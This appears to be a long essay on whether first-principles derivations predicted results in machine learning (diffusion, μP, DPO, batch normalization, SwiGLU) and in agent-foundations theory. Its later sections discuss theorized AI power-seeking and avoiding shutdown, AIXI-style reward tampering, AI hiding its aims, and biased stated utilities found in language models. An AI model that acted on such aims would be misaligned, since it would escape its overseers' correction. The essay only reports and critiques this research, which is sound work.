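A drop of ink spreads through water until the water is evenly grey. Over a very short interval, the reverse motion has the same simple mathematical form as the forward motion, even though reversing the whole process looks hopeless. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) used this idea from physics to generate data.

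A simple probability distribution, such as a bell curve, is easy to compute with but cannot describe photographs. A flexible one can, but its probabilities have to add up to 1, and calculating the constant that makes them do so is usually impractical. The diffusion method was designed to avoid this trade-off. It repeatedly adds a little noise to a picture until only noise is left, and trains a model to undo one step at a time. If each step adds little enough bell-curve noise, the reverse step also follows a bell curve, so the model only has to estimate its mean and spread. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and applies the reverse steps it has learned.

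This derivation from first principles led Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues to expect a model that was both flexible and easy to compute with. They tried it on a spiral of points, handwritten digits and small photographs. Five years later, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that such models could produce high-quality images, which, as far as they knew, no one had demonstrated before.

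Let x<sub>0</sub> be a picture and ε random noise. After t noising steps the picture has become

x<sub>t</sub> = √a<sub>t</sub> x<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − a<sub>t</sub>) ε

where a<sub>t</sub> measures how much of the original remains and falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over 1,000 steps. The network receives x<sub>t</sub> and t, and its output ε<sub>θ</sub> is a guess at the noise. The derivation gives an upper limit on how improbable the model finds real pictures. To lower that limit, training should minimize the average of

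w<sub>t</sub> ‖ε − ε<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, t)‖², with w<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>t</sub>² / (2σ<sub>t</sub>²(1 − β<sub>t</sub>)(1 − a<sub>t</sub>))

Here β<sub>t</sub> is the variance of the noise that step t adds, and σ<sub>t</sub>² is the variance of the corresponding reverse step. With the noise levels that Ho and colleagues used, and σ<sub>t</sub>² equal to β<sub>t</sub>, the weight at step 2 is about 50 times the weight at step 500. The network would therefore concentrate on removing noise too faint for anyone to notice. Ho and colleagues simply replaced every weight with 1. On CIFAR-10 they got these results:

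| Loss | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) | Bits per dimension (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the derived weights | 13.51 | 7.67 | 3.70 |
| Without them | 3.17 | 9.46 | 3.75 |

FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and the Inception score rewards images that a classifier finds recognisable and varied. Dropping the weights greatly improved the pictures by both measures. The last column shows the quantity the derivation was meant to optimize, a limit on how many bits it takes to describe each colour value in a picture. The derived weights did slightly better on this measure. The mathematics was correct, but it optimized something other than what people wanted from the images. In the model with the best pictures, more than half of the bits described details that nobody can see.

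The rest of the derivation still mattered. Dropping the weights worked only when the network predicted the noise, an approach Ho and colleagues had found by connecting the derivation to an existing theory of denoising. When the network predicted the mean of the previous step instead, training without the weights was unstable and the samples were poor.

Diffusion has held up well. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists uses in video generation, protein and material design, and weather forecasting. AlphaFold 3 also generates its structures with diffusion.

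### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Designers have to choose settings such as the learning rate before they train a network. Trying many values on a very large model costs too much, so they would like to find good values on a small model and reuse them on the large one. This often fails under the usual conventions. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate changed about tenfold as the layers widened from 256 to 8,192 units.

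Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived a remedy, maximal update parametrization (μP), from an analysis of infinitely wide networks. A unit in a wide layer adds up many terms. If n terms are random and independent, they partly cancel and their total grows like √n, but if they all have the same sign, it grows like n. Weights start out random, but each training update aligns them with their inputs. Conventions that keep signals steady at the start can therefore let the signals grow with width once training begins.

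A tiny network with one input x, n hidden units and the output (v·u)x shows the problem. Here u and v are lists of n weights, which conventionally start with variance 1 in u and 1/n in v. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θu to v and θv to u, where θ depends on the error. The new output includes the term θ(u·u)x, and u·u is about n, so the step changes the output about 32 times as much in a network 32 times as wide. Under μP, the weights in v start with variance 1/n², the learning rate for v is divided by n, and the learning rate for u is multiplied by n. The term becomes θ(u·u)x/n, which is about θx at any width.

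Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would also stop the growth, but it would slow learning in parts that don't need a lower rate. The embedding, for example, turns each token into a list of numbers by looking them up instead of adding n terms, so it would hardly learn in a wide model.

μP was also derived from first principles, and it led to a definite expectation: the settings that work best at one width should work best at another. The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in its version with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers searched for settings on a model of about 40 million parameters, 168 times smaller, at 7 per cent of the cost of training the large model once. With those settings, the large model reached a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 for a new run with the original settings. Across the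 whole set of evaluations, it was comparable to the published GPT-3 model of twice its size.

The researchers acknowledged that the comparison was flawed. Their new run of the original mistakenly used a different type of attention, and numerical problems forced them to train the μP model at higher precision. A smaller test gives cleaner evidence. With μP, they tuned settings on a 13-million-parameter version of BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, and reused them on the 350-million-parameter version. The loss was 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline. Training failed when they copied settings between the two sizes without μP.

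Many developers have adopted the method. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) cites its use in openly documented language models such as Cerebras-GPT and Falcon-H1, and says some commercial developers probably do something similar. But Kosson and colleagues found that the method works for a different reason than the one Yang and Hu gave.

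The derivation assumes that updates stay strongly aligned with a layer's inputs, while the weights as a whole stay only weakly aligned with them. In Kosson and colleagues' language models, this difference disappeared soon after training began. The theory assumes layers much wider than the number of examples in each step, but these models processed about a million tokens per step with layers at most 6,144 inputs wide. For the rest of training, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, kept the changes similar across widths, but only in a version that eventually cancels μP's adjustment. In this account, μP helps mainly by holding back the earliest updates, and a specially shaped warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually, could sometimes replace it.

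Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, gave a different explanation. For models like GPT, μP differs from the usual convention in four ways, so they tested all 16 combinations. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate was enough to make hyperparameters transfer about as well under the usual convention as under μP, and lowering it under μP brought back the instability.

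Developers may also be able to do without μP. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, used small runs to fit a formula for a single learning rate that applies to the whole network:

learning rate = 38.46 × N<sup>−0.22</sup> × D<sup>−0.35</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Zhou and colleagues compared the formula with μP on models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and got better results with the formula at both sizes. With the formula, the smaller model scored 43.51 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 42.23 per cent under μP. They also tried giving the embedding its own learning rate and gained almost nothing, so Kalra and Barkeshli's explanation may not apply to every design. Zhou and colleagues suspect that newer designs have already removed the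 problem μP was meant to solve. When they left out a component that rescales the signals used in attention, those signals grew with width again. They had also extended μP's rules to longer training, so their test was not of width alone.

The original prediction about width has held up better than the reasoning behind it, and it has done well in more direct tests. *μpscaling small models* (2026) reports that the best settings generally carried over between widths in small experiments. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings for image models carried over to wider networks of similar depth but not to a much deeper one, a case the theory does not cover.

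### Preference training without reinforcement learning

Training a language model on human preferences usually takes two stages. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers as those people would. They then use reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behavior. The process is complicated and often unstable.

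Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the two stages can become one. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π<sub>ref</sub> the same probability before this training, and r(x, y) the reward. Reinforcement learning seeks the π with the highest average reward minus β times its distance from π<sub>ref</sub>. That problem has an exact solution:

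π(y|x) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The standard Bradley–Terry model of choice assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer y<sub>w</sub> to answer y<sub>l</sub> depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers are to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

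−log σ( β log(π(y<sub>w</sub>|x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>w</sub>|x)) − β log(π(y<sub>l</sub>|x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>l</sub>|x)) )

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. The implied probability that a person would choose the preferred answer then rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. A small β therefore lets the model move far from its starting point before the loss becomes small.

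Direct preference optimization (DPO) is elegant both because it follows from first principles and because it has few parts, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues expected from the derivation that it would match reinforcement learning with much less trouble, and in their experiments it did better than proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. When GPT-4 compared summaries of Reddit posts with ones people had written, it rated DPO's summaries better 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent. Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26 per cent.

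The largest model in these tests had 6 billion parameters, and DPO's inventors ran the comparisons themselves. For dialogue, they couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base model, so they compared DPO with choosing the best of 128 answers instead.

In later comparisons, reinforcement learning with PPO did better than DPO. In 2024, Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO in all their tests, including programming contests. Hamish Ivison and colleagues found a smaller advantage for PPO the same year, up to 2.5 per cent in mathematics and 1.2 per cent in general tasks.

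The algebra shows that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same ideal solution, but they can differ in practice because real training uses a limited set of comparisons. DPO's loss covers only the answers in that set, so a model can lower the loss while becoming more likely to give answers that nobody compared. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers and the reward model scores them, which can correct this drift if the scores are reliable. DPO's lasting advantage is convenience. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with making preference training much simpler to implement and more stable.

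### Testing the reason for batch normalization

Batch normalization subtracts the mean of a unit's signals over a batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. In the subtitle of *Batch Normalization* (2015), Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy said the method speeds up training by reducing internal covariate shift. Their reasoning was that each layer would have less adapting to do if its inputs were steadier. The explanation was appealing because it traced a useful technique to one general cause.

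Rahimi had complained in 2017 that nobody had established this. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested it in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by training three versions of a standard image network on CIFAR-10: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with it immediately followed by random noise. To keep each layer's inputs shifting, they gave the noise a different mean and spread at every training step.

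The third network trained almost as well as the second and much better than the first, even though its inputs were less stable than the first's. If steady inputs had caused the improvement, the third network should have lost most of it. The same amount of noise stopped the network without batch normalization from training at all.

Because the mean and spread of the inputs might be the wrong things to measure, Santurkar and colleagues also tried a second measure, closer to the original worry about layers having to adapt. They calculated the change training would make to a layer's weights, updated all the layers before it, and calculated the change again. The difference between the two results shows how much the earlier updates altered the change to that layer. This difference was about as large in networks with batch normalization as in networks without it, and sometimes larger.

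*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) proposed that batch normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so training can safely take larger steps. The paper measured this effect and proved a version of it under certain conditions. Other ways of rescaling the signals made the inputs to each layer less stable than no rescaling, yet gave similar smoothness and performance. This is good evidence against the original explanation, that batch normalization helps by reducing covariate shift (changes in the distribution of those inputs during training), but it doesn't establish that smoothness fully explains the benefit. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts the evidence against covariate shift, but attributes the improvement to training the length and direction of the weights separately.

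The method was already a default in most deep learning models by 2018, and researchers had no reason to doubt it or stop using it when its explanation failed.

### Gated units and divine benevolence

Noam Shazeer of Google did not offer an explanation at all. Each layer of a transformer contains a small network that multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, replaces negative numbers with zero and multiplies by a second table. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried multiplying the input by two tables, W and V, and using one result to control how much of the other gets through:

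(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W<sub>2</sub>

Swish is a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones nearly to zero. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying matching entries. This version is called SwiGLU. It has three tables of weights instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the total number of weights the same.

After full training, the loss on held-out text was 1.677 for the standard design, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU, which uses a slightly different curve. A version with no curve, which multiplies xW by xV, reached 1.648. The gating therefore seems to matter more than the choice of curve. Shazeer offered no explanation for why these designs work, and attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence".

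Researchers had reason to try gating, because networks had used it since the 1990s and Yann Dauphin and colleagues had already applied it to language models. But no derivation showed that it would improve a transformer, so Huszár's worry about lucky variants applies, though an independent test largely removes it. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports a final loss of 1.807 with GEGLU and 1.865 for the standard transformer. In that test, Swish without gating made no difference, and several more elaborate redesigns did worse than the standard.

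By 2024 SwiGLU was the most widely used of these units in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) calls the theoretical reasons it works "poorly understood" and uses kernel theory to look for an explanation.

### Predictions and stories

Like a derivation, an informal explanation can come before the method. Ioffe and Szegedy gave covariate shift as their reason for inventing batch normalization, whereas the explanations of smoothness and of gating were attached to methods afterwards. The covariate shift explanation was weak because it was vague, as Lipton and Steinhardt had complained, and so it was unclear what result would count against it. Santurkar and colleagues had to supply precise definitions themselves, three years after batch normalization was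 introduced.

A more useful question is whether an explanation implies a result that experiments could disprove. Yang and Hu's theory specifies how each learning rate should change with width, so researchers can test whether, with those adjustments, the same settings suit two networks of different widths. DPO's derivation implies that a simple loss can replace reinforcement learning, and later comparisons showed how far that was true. The diffusion derivation gives an exact weight for every step, so Ho and colleagues could remove the weights, keep everything else and measure the difference.

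Later work on μP showed that a successful prediction doesn't prove the reasoning behind it. To test the reasoning, researchers have to interfere with the supposed cause and see whether the benefit disappears. Santurkar and colleagues did this by adding noise, and Kalra and Barkeshli did it by trying every combination of μP's changes. Recht and Rahimi had asked for this kind of experiment.

Knowing why a method works matters when conditions change. If μP works by preventing signals from growing, a design that already prevents this may not need it, which is what Zhou and colleagues suspect happened. If μP works by letting the embedding learn faster, developers should keep that one change. Nobody can make even conditional predictions like these about SwiGLU. This has caused developers little trouble so far, because they can replace the unit in a small model and measure the result.

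## Did the mathematics of ideal agents describe the AI that was built?

Researchers in agent foundations could not try their ideas on a small model, because the AI systems they wanted to understand did not exist yet. They studied ideal agents and expected the results to hold for any sufficiently capable system, whatever its design. Four parts of this mathematics particularly influenced alignment research: coherence arguments, AIXI, logical induction and the power-seeking theorems. Enough AI agents now exist to compare with this mathematics.

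### Coherence arguments

Inconsistent preferences can lose an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will always pay $1 to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with a cherry and $100. It pays $1 for a banana, $1 for an apple and $1 for a cherry, and now has the fruit it started with and $97. After 33 such rounds, it has a cherry and $1.

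Nobody can pump money this way out of an agent that ranks the fruits by a number, because each swap would have to raise the number, and a circle of swaps ends at the number where it started. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, the agent always maximizes the expected value of some utility function. One condition forbids circular preferences like the ones above. Another, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them.

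Alignment researchers concluded from such results that a very capable agent would act as if it maximized expected utility, because it would not throw away money or anything else it valued. They expected the agent to pursue its goal consistently, gather resources and resist changes to that goal. The argument was elegant because it seemed to derive all this from first principles, for every possible design.

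In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximizes the function that gives 1 to a history with exactly those twitches and 0 to every other. Even the agent that lost $99 maximizes a function that values the swapping. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts this as technically sound. So if some behaviour is not goal-directed, maximizing a utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

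*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends the weaker claim that agents are under some pressure to become goal-directed. An agent that already cares somewhat about outcomes does worse because of its inconsistencies, so it has a reason to remove them. Shah also conceded that the theory is no longer empty if we know how a system would behave in every situation, not just how it did behave. But he maintained that coherence doesn't imply danger without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely.

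The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. He checked the theorems alignment researchers cited and found none proving that an agent risks choosing a strategy worse than another available one unless it maximizes expected utility. Researchers had written for about fifteen years as if the theorems proved this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, proved that an agent's preferences meet their four conditions exactly when the agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but not that breaking a condition puts the agent at any disadvantage.

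Completeness is the condition where this matters most. Suppose an agent cannot rank a mountain holiday against a beach holiday, and an extra dollar on either side would not settle it. It might swap the mountains for the beach, then the beach for the mountains minus $1, and lose a dollar. But it can avoid the loss by a simple rule: never take an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. The agent then never pays for nothing, and yet no utility function describes it. (If the two holidays had equal utility, a dollar would have to break the tie.)

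Defenders replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had used the term more loosely, for results showing that if an agent avoids a particular way of defeating itself, we can view it as consistent in a corresponding way, and theorems of that form do exist. John Wentworth and David Lorell also argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences is like a committee whose members can veto each other's trades, and that the members would often gain by agreeing in advance how to fill the gaps. These replies preserve much of the mathematics, but they don't show that it applies to every capable agent. Each relies on a premise about what the agent cares about, and for a trained network that premise has to be tested by experiment.

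### Do language models have utility functions?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the experiment on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly made each model choose between two of them. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the numbers that best fitted this formula:

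P(model picks x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, so when the gap equals the square root in the denominator, the model picks x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted the formula better. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for someone choosing by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the utilities were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States.

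Nobody had trained these models to satisfy the theorem, so the result is the best evidence that the mathematics of ideal agents describes real systems. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) objects to the forced choices. It tested how models value different countries and found that a scale with no neutral answer produced a ranking, while adding a neutral option changed the outcome. It concludes that the way models are asked about their preferences largely creates those preferences.

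Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the assumption that a model has one ranking plus random noise. Under that assumption, a model that picks A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time should pick A over C at least 90 per cent of the time. A model that picks A over C only 70 per cent of the time breaks this rule, even though its usual choices still rank A above B above C. The seven models they tested broke the rule far more often than chance would explain, and the wording or order of the questions did not account for it. One model preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

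Chawla and colleagues often got better predictions by assuming that a model switches among several consistent rankings, like those of voters with different opinions. They suggest that models may contain plural preferences. However, it took about four rankings to account for one model's answers about which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. That question has a correct answer, so some of the inconsistency probably comes from ignorance. The models they tested were also fairly small, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and a single ranking was enough for one of the largest on three of the four tasks.

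Numerical judgments are a harder test than choices. If a model says someone would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, it should also say they would pay $7 to exchange the pen for the mug. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked relationships like this one and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to the theory. It found that a model's ordering of options is relatively stable but the strength of its preferences is not, and still calls it broadly reasonable to treat models as agents with measurable preferences.

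The alignment argument depends on preferences that guide action, but a model can state a preference without having to act on it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore had twenty leading models carry out the tasks they chose. It found that different models tend to prefer similar tasks, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for stated preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated Mazeika's method on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted about 94 per cent of new choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome each piece was written for preferred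 the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to do well produced the better piece 77 per cent of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. Zhou and Ackerman's result limits that conclusion to decisions that resemble the original questions. The theory of ideal agents led people to expect much more than a utility function that predicts what a model will say when offered two options but not how hard it will work for either.

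### Errors that serve no goal

If AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable, their mistakes should increasingly look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same question many times and divided its error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that answers 3 half the time and 5 half the time has an average squared error of 17, of which 16 comes from bias (the average answer is 4) and 1 from variance. A model that alternates between −3 and 5 has the same average squared error, but 1 comes from bias and 16 from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 6 per cent for the first model and 94 per cent for the second.

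Researchers measured how much of the error in AI models' answers came from variance (inconsistency between attempts) rather than bias (consistent mistakes). They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

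*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not determine the conclusion. For instance, questions that take long reasoning are also harder, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. They partly addressed this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question, and found that the long attempts were about as accurate but much less consistent.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticizes the paper's definition of incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. By that definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent, though it hardly makes mistakes, and the ratio doesn't measure whether the model would pursue a harmful goal. The post also complains that the paper assumes away an AI that hides its aims. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that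 such an AI would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so it would show up as bias. That is true if the test gives the AI an occasion to act on its aims, which a multiple-choice science question doesn't do.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that their tasks had clear and correct objectives. They expect that when developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, bias will dominate as the model improves, because it will get better at doing the wrong thing. Their results therefore count against the idea that intelligence alone produces coherent pursuit of a goal, but not against the older worry about giving a capable system the wrong goal.

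### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an ideal agent that can learn to act in any environment a computer could simulate. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which includes a reward r. At time t, with a planning horizon m, it chooses

argmax<sub>a(t)</sub> Σ<sub>e(t)</sub> … max<sub>a(m)</sub> Σ<sub>e(m)</sub> [r(t) + … + r(m)] Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

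The last sum covers every program q that would output exactly those percepts, including the ones the agent has already received, when run on a chosen universal computer and given the agent's actions. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a 10-bit hypothesis counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. In the rest of the formula, the agent picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaging over what it might perceive and assuming that it will choose its best action at each later step.

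AIXI makes very few assumptions and is as general as an agent can be. No computer can run it, because it considers infinitely many programs and some of them never stop. Its admirers hoped instead that it would define perfect behaviour, which real systems would approach as they improved. AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible by the measure that Hutter later proposed with Shane Legg.

In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike, who later co-led alignment research at OpenAI, showed how much the agent's behaviour depends on the choice of universal computer. Consider the hypothesis that the world behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but never gives another reward once the agent acts. We can choose a universal computer on which this hypothesis has a very short program and so gets, say, 90 per cent of the weight. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent receives 0.2 per step for doing nothing,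 then acting can be worth at most 0.1 per step on average. The agent therefore does nothing, sees exactly what the hypothesis predicted, and never finds out that it is false.

Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable choice of computer can lock AIXI into almost any behaviour in this way, provided that the behaviour earns some minimum reward. An AIXI defined with one computer can also score close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's measure if the measure uses a different computer. AIXI is optimal in one sense whichever computer defines it, because no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is optimal in this sense, including one that acts at random.

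The description-length theorem for classifiers has a similar weakness because it depends on the description language, but a poor language only loosens the guarantee. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, recovers from a poor choice of language because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed. An agent sees only the results of its own actions, so a bad starting assumption can keep it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct that assumption.

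In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation of AIXI that learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man. Today's agents came from neural networks trained on text and then on tasks, and AIXI contributed little to their design beyond inspiration. AIXI was more useful for thinking about failure. Because it maximizes the reward signal rather than what the signal was meant to measure, researchers used it to argue that a capable agent would tamper with the signal if it could. They also noticed that AIXI treats itself as outside the world, so it can't represent something in the world altering or destroying its own machinery.

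### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory requires any mathematical statement that follows from the axioms to have probability 1, even if nobody could find a proof in a lifetime. But real reasoners have to guess about calculations they haven't finished. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a solution that works like a market.

The market sells shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, so its price acts as a probability. Prices change daily while a slow but reliable theorem prover runs in the background. They satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time can exploit the market. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. Until a statement's truth is known, the definition values the trader's shares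 under every assignment of true and false that is logically consistent with what the prover has established so far.

For example, suppose the market priced "this digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for each of an endless series of distant digits. A trader who bought 1,000 of these shares would pay $50 and, if about a tenth of the digits are 7s, collect about $100. The trader could keep doing this and gain without limit, so a market that satisfies the criterion must move to about 10 cents long before anyone computes the digits.

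Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce such prices. The algorithm gives each possible trader a budget, combines them all into one trader, and each day finds prices at which the combined trader cannot profit. The researchers then derived many properties from the criterion alone. The prices become consistent in the limit, reflect patterns well before the prover confirms them, and give sensible probabilities to statements about the market's own future prices.

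Logical induction solved an old problem, and its elegance lay in a provable guarantee from which many others followed. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the theory has mainly been used to develop more theory. In 2023, for instance, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer adapted the idea to an agent that makes decisions. The AI systems that now prove hard theorems are trained networks that nobody designed as logical inductors. Researchers could test whether these networks revise their mathematical guesses as the theory describes, but published work connecting agent foundations to language models has mostly consisted of asking the models what they would do in philosophers' puzzles.

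### The power-seeking theorems

Alignment researchers had long suspected that agents with very different goals would share some aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues, including Shah, proved a version of this idea for optimal policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal one earns the most reward possible.

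A hypothetical robot can either switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then settle in any of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. In 18 of them, the highest reward is in a state the robot can reach only by staying on, so an optimal robot that gives most weight to the reward in its final state stays on in three-quarters of the cases. With 99 such states instead of three, it would stay on in 99 per cent.

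The general theorem uses a symmetry argument. If the options after one action include a copy of all the options after another, with the states relabelled, then swapping the labels turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. So for any reward function, at least half of its rearrangements make it optimal to keep more options open. The result holds only if rewards depend on states of the world. If they can depend on the exact sequence of actions, as in Shah's example of the twitching robot, the bias towards keeping options open disappears.

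Many people cited the theorems as evidence that trained AI systems would seek power, a use Turner came to criticize. The theorems concern how many reward functions would lead a perfect optimizer to seek power. Developers adjust a network step by step, using the reward to determine each adjustment, rather than drawing a reward function at random and obtaining its optimal policy. Turner argued that a network trained step by step need not end up seeking reward or optimizing any simple function of the state of the world.

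The power-seeking theorems are still correct. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels shows why counting solutions can mislead. Countless settings of a network's connection strengths fit the training photographs and fail on new ones, but training usually finds settings that do well. We can't predict much about which solution training will reach from the number of possible solutions unless we also know the inductive bias, which the theorems leave out.

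### The funder and the institute

MIRI did much of this work. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research and MIRI's largest potential funder, had to judge it in 2016, long before the outcome was known. It asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to assess five of MIRI's papers. Based on the reviews, it thought the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work, but it called this conclusion particularly tentative and gave MIRI $500,000.

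Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical safety programme, published a fuller assessment in 2017. Dewey estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that MIRI's theory would significantly help people build safe AI if the theory matured and little other alignment research existed, and about 10 per cent after allowing for other research. Dewey could find no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to fix or design a real one, and argued that a theory fit for advanced AI should have some application to existing AI. Few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the work, even among those who took the risks seriously. Dewey thought it more promising to train systems to reason as people do, using human examples and feedback.

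Nate Soares replied for MIRI that later engineering had needed the basic theory of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and that AI seemed to be the same kind of problem. Dewey thought a 10 per cent chance that this was right was enough to justify some funding, especially as few others would pay for such work. Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, partly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed the logical induction paper very favourably.

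Much of Dewey's 20 per cent came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of 2017. The AI that was built does resemble it, and developers now shape language models with training close to the kind Dewey preferred. Strictly speaking, nobody has tested the forecast, because it was about a mature version of the theory, which was never developed.

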